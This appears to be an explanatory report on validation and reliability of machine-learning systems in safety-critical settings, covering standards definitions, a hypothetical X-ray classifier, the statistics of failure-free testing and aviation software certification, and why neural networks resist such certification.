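# Validation and reliability of machine-learning systems in critical applications, and what benchmarks can show

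## What do validation and reliability mean, and how do they differ?

In engineering, validation means confirming with evidence that a system meets the requirements of an intended use. Reliability is the system's ability to keep working as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers applied both ideas to aircraft and medical devices long before machine learning, and they now apply them to systems with a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by developers.

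Validity and reliability matter most in critical applications, where a failure can injure people or cause large losses. Much of the evidence about machine-learning systems comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring procedure. A high score shows that a system did well on those tasks. It may also show that the system suits a particular use, or will keep working in it, depending on what "valid" and "reliable" mean, and people use both words loosely.

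In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants software that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologists' queue. Its core is an image classifier that developers trained on thousands of labelled X-rays, without writing rules for what a collapsed lung looks like. The hospital requires the classifier to flag at least 95% of the images that show a collapsed lung and at most 10% of the others. Staff test it on 2,000 images from the past year, of which 200 show a collapsed lung. It flags 194 of the 200 (97%) and 144 of the other 1,800 (8%), so the hospital accepts it.

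### Validation and verification

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". NIST took this definition from ISO 9000:2015, a quality management vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and its wording is not specific to AI. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) gives the same definition in *Validation*, an entry on its website, which takes it from a railway quality standard.

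A system can be validated only for a "specific intended use". The hospital uses the software to sort a queue of images, all of which a radiologist will eventually read. If the vendor sold the same software as a replacement for the radiologist, the hospital's test would not validate it for that use.

Verification, a related term, means confirming that a system fulfils its specified requirements, whether or not those requirements suit the use. For example, suppose that most of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, when the hospital took the image. A classifier that had learned to recognise drains would pass the test, and would pass again in later years on similar images. But the hospital sorts the queue to find untreated patients, who have no drain, so the software would fail at its job even though it reliably met its specification.

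More testing of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare the requirement with the system's use, which here would mean testing on untreated patients alone.

### Reliability, phrase by phrase

NIST takes its definition of reliability from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. That vocabulary adapted the definition from *reliability* (2015), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia. The entry defines reliability as the ability of an "item" "to perform as required, without failure, for a ...". An item can be anything from a single part to a whole system, according to the IEC's *Mathematical expressions for reliability, availability, maintainability and maintenance support terms* (2016).

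That latitude matters for software that people work with. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no component seems to have failed by itself. Anyone who claims reliability therefore has to name the item, whether that is the classifier alone or the classifier together with the queue and the radiologists.

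The words "as required" mean that a system can be judged reliable only against a requirement that somebody has set. Zhao (2026) adds in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that users of the same program may have different requirements, so an assessor must specify both the intended use and what counts as a failure. Requirements can also cover more than correct answers. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as failures even when the final output is right.

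Whether a system runs "without failure" depends on what counts as a failure. In a year like the test year, the hospital's classifier would miss about six collapsed lungs. If each missed image is a failure, the classifier has almost no chance of a failure-free year. If a failure is a year in which it misses more than 5% of collapsed lungs, the same classifier has a good chance of avoiding one. The hospital also needs a procedure for deciding whether a failure has occurred, which software testers call an oracle. Here the oracle is a radiologist's reading of the same image. Zhao stresses that a failure is separate from the judgement about it. If the radiologist and the classifier both overlook a small collapse, the hospital records a success.

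The "given time interval" need not be calendar time. Electropedia also allows operating cycles or distance run, as long as the claim states the unit. An accuracy figure such as 97% has no interval. Software does not wear out, and a frozen classifier will give the same output for the same image in ten years. Zhao attributes the uncertainty to the assessor not knowing which inputs trigger failures or which inputs will occur in future. Reliability can therefore be expressed as a number even for software, and a separate Electropedia entry, for *reliability* as a measure, defines it as the probability of performing as required over the interval.

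Finally, the "given conditions" include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. For the classifier, these would be its place in the workflow, the number of images per hour, the scanners and their settings, and the vendor's updates. According to Pan and colleagues, evidence gathered under one set of conditions holds only while those conditions remain materially unchanged. The operator must document any change to the model or the workflow and retest whatever it affects.

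Validation is an activity that ends on a date with a result, while reliability is a property that a system has or lacks over a period, whether or not anybody has tested it. The two overlap when the requirement covers a period of time. If the hospital had required 95% in every month of the next three years, it would have needed evidence of reliability to validate the classifier, and one run on last year's images would have been weak evidence. Because it required only the two percentages, it can fairly call the classifier validated, but that result doesn't show that the classifier is reliable.

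### Operational design domain and operational profile

The "given conditions" can be defined more exactly as an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where developers use it to specify the roads, speeds, weather and light in which a car may drive itself. The classifier's domain might be frontal chest images of adults from three named scanner models. An image of a child lies outside it, and the hospital's test doesn't measure how well the classifier works on such images.

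An operational profile is the probability distribution over the demands and conditions that a system meets in use. It includes how often each kind of case occurs, whereas the domain only sets which cases are in scope. Two hospitals can both stay within the domain and still have very different profiles.

The mix of cases can decide whether a system counts as reliable. Suppose that 160 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the acceptance test were on images from a fixed scanner, and the classifier missed two of them. The other 40 were on images from a portable bedside machine, and it missed four. In total, it missed six of the 200, or 3%. A second hospital treats more patients in intensive care, so 40 of its 200 collapsed lungs are on fixed-scanner images and 160 are on portable ones. If the error rate for each machine carries over, the classifier will miss about 16 or 17 of the 200 there. It will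 flag just under 92%, so the second hospital, which also requires 95%, should reject the same software.

Zhao uses conventional software to show that the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A program with many faults that rarely cause failures can therefore be more reliable than one with a few that often do, and how often a fault causes failures depends on the user.

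### Accuracy and robustness

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values or to values accepted as true. In medicine, the accepted value is often another doctor's opinion. NIST wants accuracy figures to be paired with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and suggests breaking results down by segments of the data. In the invented case, such a breakdown reveals the problem with portable machines, which the overall figure of 97% hides.

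Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". An earlier ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI used "any circumstances". The committee sensibly softened this, since no system performs equally well under all circumstances. NIST treats robustness as another word for generalisability and extends it to uses that nobody anticipated, where the system should at least minimise potential harm.

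A system can be reliable without being robust, and the reverse is also possible. A classifier that meets the hospital's requirement all year on one scanner model but performs poorly on all others is reliable under its stated conditions but not robust. A classifier that flags 90% of collapsed lungs on every scanner in the country is robust, but it isn't reliable because 90% is below the hospital's requirement.

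### How NIST joins the two

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the institute released in January 2023 for voluntary use, has made "valid and reliable" a stock phrase. The framework has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other six are:

- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

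NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, except "accountable and transparent", which is a vertical box beside them that relates to all the rest. NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A classifier that protects patients' privacy and explains its outputs is no help if those outputs are wrong. The condition is not sufficient, and NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable.

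NIST introduces its definition of reliability as coming from "the same standard" as its definition of validation, but it cites ISO 9000:2015 for validation and ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 for reliability. The discrepancy reflects a difference in origin. Validation comes from quality management, where a supplier shows a customer that a product meets a need, while reliability comes from the engineering of equipment that has to keep running. The ISO/IEC vocabulary's examples of trustworthiness characteristics include reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety, but not validity. NIST put validity and reliability together, and a reader who takes "valid and reliable" for a single property will tend to accept evidence for one as evidence for both.

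The source documents for these definitions are also changing. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the fifth edition of ISO 9000, replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some definitions, so NIST now cites a superseded edition. The British Standards Institution lists ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) as current but under review. NIST is also revising its own framework. According to its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these subjects is relevant to the definitions of validation and reliability.

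### Two other meanings of the same words

In machine learning, a validation set is labelled data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. They then measure the chosen version on a test set that they did not use to make the choice. A "validation accuracy" of 97% is therefore a by-product of tuning, and it is often slightly too high because the developers picked the version that did best on the validation set. It is not measured against any intended use or requirement. A hospital that reads "validated on 10,000 images" in a brochure should find out which kind of validation the vendor means.

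Psychologists apply both words to measurement. A test is reliable if its scores are consistent, for example if the same person gets a similar result on another day or from another examiner. It is valid to the extent that evidence supports the interpretation of its scores. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable in the psychologists' sense. If it has to be accurate to within half a kilogram, it is unreliable by the IEC's definition, because it fails every time someone steps on it.

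A frozen classifier can behave like the scale, giving the same wrong answer for the same image on every run. One definition from computing is closer to the psychologists' usage. For cybersecurity, the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", though "intended" still implies a requirement. Writing about benchmarks draws on both traditions, with some reason, since the psychologists' questions apply to the benchmark as a measuring instrument and the engineers' questions apply to the system being tested.

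### Reliability and safety

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, safety means that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Safety is therefore judged by the potential for harm, whereas reliability is judged by whether the system meets its requirements.

The classifier could be unreliable but still safe. If it crashes every week with a clear error message, and the radiologists go back to reading the images in order of arrival, the crashes are a nuisance but add no new danger. Even a reliable classifier could be unsafe. The requirement allows it to miss one collapsed lung in twenty, so if the radiologists come to trust the queue and leave unflagged images until the next morning, some patients whose collapsed lungs were missed may come to harm even though the software meets its requirement.

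Reliability and safety interact, as Zhao notes. Frequent harmless errors lower reliability without creating a hazard, while a security breach can cause both a failure of service and harm. Evidence of reliability can support an argument for safety, but somebody still has to analyse what could go wrong around the system, whom it would hurt, and what would stop it. For the hospital, much of this hazard analysis concerns how long an unflagged image may wait.

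### What the hospital's test leaves open

The acceptance test showed that this version of the software met two thresholds on last year's images from the hospital's own scanners, judged against its radiologists' readings. If those images represent the patients the hospital wants to find, it has validated the classifier for sorting its queue.

The hospital knows less about how the classifier will perform next year. The classifier may stay the same while the images change, because the hospital opens an intensive care ward, technicians adjust the exposure settings or a bad flu season brings in different patients. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data in use differ from the test data. The hospital can reduce its uncertainty by checking a sample of cases every month, and NIST describes such ongoing testing or monitoring as a common way to assess systems already in use.

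If the hospital adds a scanner model that is not among the three in the operational design domain, the acceptance test results do not apply to it. The new scanner's images may differ in contrast or resolution in ways that a radiologist would hardly notice but that could change the classifier's output. The hospital would have to test images from the new scanner to find out whether they do.

The software can fail to be useful in another population even if its error rates stay the same. In the acceptance test, one image in ten showed a collapsed lung, and 194 of the 338 images the classifier flagged were real cases. A screening clinic might find one collapsed lung in a thousand images, and the classifier would then flag about 80 healthy people for each real case. It would still meet both thresholds, but very few of the people it moved to the top of the queue would need priority.

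## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

The hospital's classifier missed six of 200 collapsed lungs, or 3%, and the hospital allows up to 5%. But a classifier that misses 5.8% in the long run would do at least this well in about one such test in twenty. The hospital therefore can't claim with 95% confidence, the level engineers usually want, that the true miss rate is within its limit. It would need more cases, and the number grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls.

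### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers call each occasion on which a system has to act a demand. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on the next demand from its operational profile. Zhao writes it as a sum over all possible demands x:

pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. If an assessor sorts demands into groups, F becomes the failure rate within each group. At the hospital, 80% of the collapsed lungs are imaged on fixed scanners, and the classifier misses 1.25% of these. The other 20% are imaged on portable machines, where it misses 10%. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is therefore 0.8 × 0.0125 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.03.

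If demands are independent of one another, the chance of handling n of them without a failure is (1 − pfd)^n.

For a system that runs continuously, such as a flight control computer, engineers use a failure rate λ per hour. If λ is constant, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

The two formulas are closely related. A control program that reads K inputs an hour, and fails on each with a small probability p, survives t hours with probability (1 − p)^(Kt). This is almost exactly e^(−Kpt), so the failure rate is Kp per hour. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the program has a 99% chance of completing a 10-hour flight but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 hours.

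### What a test without failures shows

Suppose that a system handles n test demands and never fails. If its true pfd were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

"95% confidence" in the bound means that any system with a pfd above it had less than a 5% chance of passing. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n.

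To claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below one in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 demands without a failure. A claim of one in 10,000 needs 29,956. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer demands than tightening the target does. For example, claiming one in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands. The derivation uses only the count of passes and failures, so it applies equally to a hand-written shutdown program and a trained classifier. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover to support a reliability claim.

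Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a real case in which a nuclear utility volunteered to show its regulator that the software in a reactor's main shutdown system had a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 1,000 or better. The plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands with no failures. For each demand, the testers picked a type of accident, such as a pipe break, and then details such as the break's size and location, using the probabilities they expected in operation. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler second shutdown system without software.

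### Four assumptions behind the bound

The test cases have to be drawn from the operational profile. Good results on three thousand images from fixed scanners are weak evidence of reliability in a ward that uses portable ones, although testers can sometimes correct for a known mismatch by reweighting the results.

The system also has to stay the same. Strictly, a vendor's update resets the count to zero unless someone can show that the update doesn't affect the failures in question.

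Testers have to notice every failure. If the radiologists who check the classifier overlook half of its misses, 3,000 tests with no recorded failures support only a claim that it fails at most once in 500 cases.

Finally, the tests have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 images come from 300 patients, and the classifier gets either all or none of a patient's ten images right. The hospital then has only 300 independent tests, and its bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses a model in which the result of one test affects the chance of failure in the next. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result. A system with a pfd of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, and tests after the first would provide no further evidence.

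### After a failure

A tester can still support a reliability claim after one failure, but needs more demands to do so. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below one in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 demands with no failures or 4,742 with one. At 99% confidence, the numbers are 4,603 and 6,636.

Those figures assume that nobody modifies the system. In practice, a nuclear regulator will not license software with a known fault, so the developers repair it, which changes the system. The regulator in the nuclear case proposed to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because it ignores the evidence an early failure gives about the software's quality. If developers keep repeating the same test, the system will also pass eventually, whatever its pfd.

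Littlewood and Wright would count the earlier failure when setting the length of the next test. If the system fails on its 1,000th demand, it has to handle another 5,635 without a failure. If it fails on the last demand of the first test, another 2,033 are enough. They prefer a stricter version, which states the requirement as a prediction, for example a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure. Under that rule, even a failure on the last demand leads to a second test of 4,627 demands, slightly longer than the first. Neither version allows for a repair that introduces a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright admit that they have no good model of such a repair.

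### The targets in industry and aviation

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SIL). Each level has one set of failure limits for systems that act on demand and another for systems that run continuously. The table also shows how much failure-free testing would support a claim that a system meets each level's upper limit, at 95% confidence.

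| Level | Limit on pfd | Demands without failure | Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

A good simulator can run enough tests for claims on the demand scale, but testing on the hourly scale soon becomes impractical, since 300 million hours is about 34,000 years. Even for SIL 1, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, puts the testing needed for 99% confidence at nearly 500,000 hours, all on one version of the software and under the conditions of the intended use. The chapter also warns against relaxing those conditions even a little, because software can behave very differently after a small change in its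 inputs.

Civil aviation is stricter. Regulators require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, a limit they usually express as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this limit because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The American rule excluded software faults from the figure, but Littlewood and Strigini object that a limit derived from a risk analysis has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

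Aircraft software is much more reliable in service than anyone can prove beforehand. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, often said to be about the best that realistic testing can show. With 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would cause about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes.

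### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what it would take to measure such rates directly in conventional software. Their example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If testers run several copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is the mean time to failure divided by the number of copies.

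| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours | 114,155 |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours | 114 |

These times are optimistic because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that more than ten copies of such a system are rarely affordable.

They do identify one case where the test is shorter, which is when a system receives very few inputs in service and testers can run each one quickly. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. This helps with emergency shutdown systems, which seldom have to act, but not with flight control, where the program handles ten or more inputs every second and a test input takes at least as long as a real one.

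Redundancy does not avoid the need for long testing. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The rate of joint failure therefore has to be measured, and when it is very low, measuring it takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

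Building the same function without software does not help either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the difficulty comes from mistakes in complex designs, and a circuit of equal complexity can contain just as many.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance that a system will run for another t hours without failing, given that it has already run for t₀ hours without a failure. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

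An assessor with no prior knowledge might treat all failure rates as equally likely. A clean run of t₀ hours has probability e^(−λt₀), so afterwards the assessor's belief in each rate λ is proportional to that quantity. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over these beliefs gives

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor can be 50% sure of the next 1,000 hours, but 95% sure of only the next 53 and 99% sure of only the next ten. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the system must first run for 10⁹ hours without a failure.

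The paper concedes that one can argue about how to represent ignorance, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several powers of ten. In its example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will run only 1,000 hours of testing, essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

### Why removing bugs is too slow

Developers repair a program when it fails, so they might hope to predict its final reliability from how much it improves with each repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of repair. On the fitted trend, each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the 10⁻⁹ target for a 10-hour mission requires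 a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the trend reaches after 23 repairs.

The last remaining bug causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues so far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

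IBM data in a 1984 paper by Adams show why a fault count is a poor guide to reliability and how long the tail of rare faults can be. A single copy of a program with 1,000 faults, each surfacing about once in 5,000 years, would fail only about once in five years. With 10,000 copies in use, each of those faults would surface about twice a year. Adams also found that, for some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to make the software worse as better.

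A fault count can still limit the failure rate if we also know how long the program has run. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, show that a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t) after t hours of use, where e is about 2.718. The bound is easy to explain if developers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it appears. A fault with a high rate has probably been removed by time t, and one with a low rate adds little to the failure rate. A fault with a rate of exactly 1/t contributes the most, 1/(e·t) on average. A program that started with 20 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should therefore fail at most about once in 1,360 hours. Even for a program that started with a single fault, it takes about 370 million hours of use to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

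Only a large fleet in service accumulates that much use, and Bishop proposes relying on it to find and correct faults. In his hypothetical avionics example, the software has one dangerous fault and a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. One failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, and each failure gives engineers a one-in-ten chance of finding and correcting the fault. If repairs take three months, the average accident rate over the life of the fleet is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ without repairs. Bishop acknowledges that this average hides the higher risk to the first passengers, who fly with the unrepaired software. Certification bodies did not accept the argument.

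### Adding evidence from before the test

If testing alone is too weak, the assessor has to use other evidence as well, such as a mathematical proof, a code inspection or the record of similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pfd. An engineer may be able to defend the claim that a program probably has no dangerous fault, but hardly anyone could defend a complete distribution.

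*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a complete prior distribution. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and reports the result for the one least favourable to the system.

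In Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the assessor makes a single statement, a probability P that the software has no fault of the dangerous kind. They prove that the least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − P, on one value q of the pfd. After n demands without a failure, the chance of surviving another m is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

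The worst case is an intermediate value of q, which a computer can find easily. If q were large, the software would almost certainly have failed the test, and with a tiny q it would hardly ever fail in future. The next table compares the results for long tests with those of an assessor who starts from ignorance.

| Future use compared with the test | No prior knowledge | P = 50% | P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
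| One tenth as long | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 60% | 93% |

An assessor who initially gives the software only even odds of being free of dangerous faults can be 83% sure, instead of 50%, that it will run without failure for as long again as it was tested. For use much longer than the test, however, that probability falls back towards P, the assessor's initial probability that the software has no dangerous faults, so the claim depends almost entirely on that initial belief.

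So P needs good evidence, which is scarce. Littlewood and Strigini apply the standard rule that after n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no knowledge should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a company would need eight fault-free products in a row to justify 90% confidence that the ninth is fault-free, and nobody can be certain that the first eight had no faults. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, modelled families of similar products and found that even a perfect record adds only modestly to confidence in a new one. Strigini and Povyakalo propose claiming only that a product is probably either fault-free or very close to it, a claim that past operation can support.

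A system with a high P can also be seriously dangerous. For example, 90% confidence that an avionics program has no catastrophic fault might formally satisfy the rule that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the life of the aircraft type. But if there is a 10% chance that the program causes such a failure on one flight in 100, few people would agree to fly. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore want separate evidence that the pfd is low even if there are faults.

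*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to assessors who can give probabilities for several ranges of the pfd, and to tests in which the system failed on some demands. Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation. For example, a prior that gives the most cautious forecast for the next 1,000 demands may give an optimistic answer about whether the pfd is below one in 10,000.

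The basic method still assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption and considered assessors who saw a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. As tests without failures accumulated, these assessors' confidence that the probability of failure on demand was below one in 10,000 at first rose almost as fast as under independence, then levelled off and eventually fell towards zero. In the least favourable case, a very long run without failures is stronger evidence that the tests are too easy, or that the checker misses failures, than that the software is good.

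Computing is now cheap enough for engineers to run enormous numbers of simulated demands, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. They reject the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other authors often attribute to them, since what a test can show depends on the system and the budget. But the protection system of a reactor then planned for Britain needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the requirement twenty years earlier at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. By the rule above, demonstrating that would take three billion demands without a failure, and the simulator and the program that checks the answers would have to be trustworthy throughout.

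## Why are learned components harder to certify than rule-based software?

Regulators approve flight software for airliners mainly on evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked it, because no practical amount of testing can show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Much of that evidence requires people to say what each part of a program is for. Nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts.

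### How aviation certifies conventional software

Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a guideline from the American standards body RTCA. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, it appeared in December 2011 and, like its predecessor, DO-178B, sets objectives for developers to meet.

Engineers first work out what a software failure could do to the aircraft. As Rushby explains in *Aircraft Software Certification*, software whose failure could be catastrophic gets level A, and the scale runs down to level E. Software at a higher level must meet more objectives and pass stricter checks.

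Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that help slow an aircraft after landing. For example, a simplified requirement for the software that controls them might be to deploy them when the wheels are carrying weight and spinning, and the pilot has armed the lever. Reviewers check that the requirements are precise, consistent and testable, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a given output is right.

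Developers then record which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code serves. This lets them find missing functions, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that could do harm in flight. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the software should do everything intended and nothing else. Reviewers also read the code against the requirements, and might notice that a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

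Testers write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that the result either shows that the tests are adequate or helps testers improve them. An unexecuted line points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

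The simplest measure is statement coverage, for which the tests must execute every statement. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* gives level C as the lowest level that requires it. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the spoiler rule:

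| Wheels carry weight | Wheels are spinning | Lever is armed | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each of the last three tests differs from the first in one condition, and the outcome changes each time. If the programmer had left out the check on the lever, the last test would fail. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a rule with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while MC/DC needs as few as 11. NASA recommends MC/DC in its software handbook for when testing every combination is impractical.

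Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that aviation relies on structural coverage because nobody has found an objective way to measure software quality through testing, and the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for software. Coverage at least shows how complete the tests are.

### The same steps for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants to certify a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images and triggers the emergency brake. The network's weights are harder to certify than the program that runs it. That program multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, so engineers can specify, review and test it like any other code.

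A vision system might be required to detect every pedestrian within 60 metres, but someone then has to define a pedestrian. The definition should presumably include a person in a wheelchair, a child in a costume and someone half hidden behind a mattress they are carrying, but exclude a mannequin or a person on a poster. Even a perfect definition in words would not be enough, because the detector receives pixel values and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a person. Developers therefore use machine learning, with labelled images in place of a specification, which leaves the right answer undefined for anything unlike those images.

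The operating conditions are hard to specify too. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) notes that engineers can often state the range of a single parameter, such as speed, but can hardly define in advance how parameters interact when weather is involved. Their descriptions are therefore often incomplete, although certification requires complete ones. The paper proposes deriving the operational design domain from recorded data. A new condition would count as inside the domain if it is close enough to recorded ones. This could help a car recognise unfamiliar weather, but it would not give engineers a definition of a pedestrian.

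Requirements are also difficult to trace to specific parts of a learned component. The spoiler code represents "lever is armed" with a single variable, but no single weight in the detector stands for "child" or "dusk", and a typical weight affects the output for many kinds of image. Developers can link the requirement to the weights as a whole, but that doesn't show whether the network has learned something unintended. For example, it may rely on zebra crossings to recognise pedestrians and miss people who cross elsewhere.

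Reviewers may find serious mistakes by reading the training program and inspecting the images and labels. But they would learn very little about how the detector behaves on a wet night from reading its millions of weights.

Full statement coverage shows almost nothing about a simple neural network, because its code has no branches and the first test image executes every statement. A stricter criterion could treat each neuron as a decision and require tests to switch it both on and off. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each is either on or off. A modest set of images might switch every neuron both ways, but the network's output depends on the combination of neurons that are on. With 300 such neurons there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns, although some may be impossible. When tests miss a branch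 in conventional code, the tester can look up the requirement behind it, but individual neurons have no such requirements, so the tester cannot tell what is missing when one never switches on.

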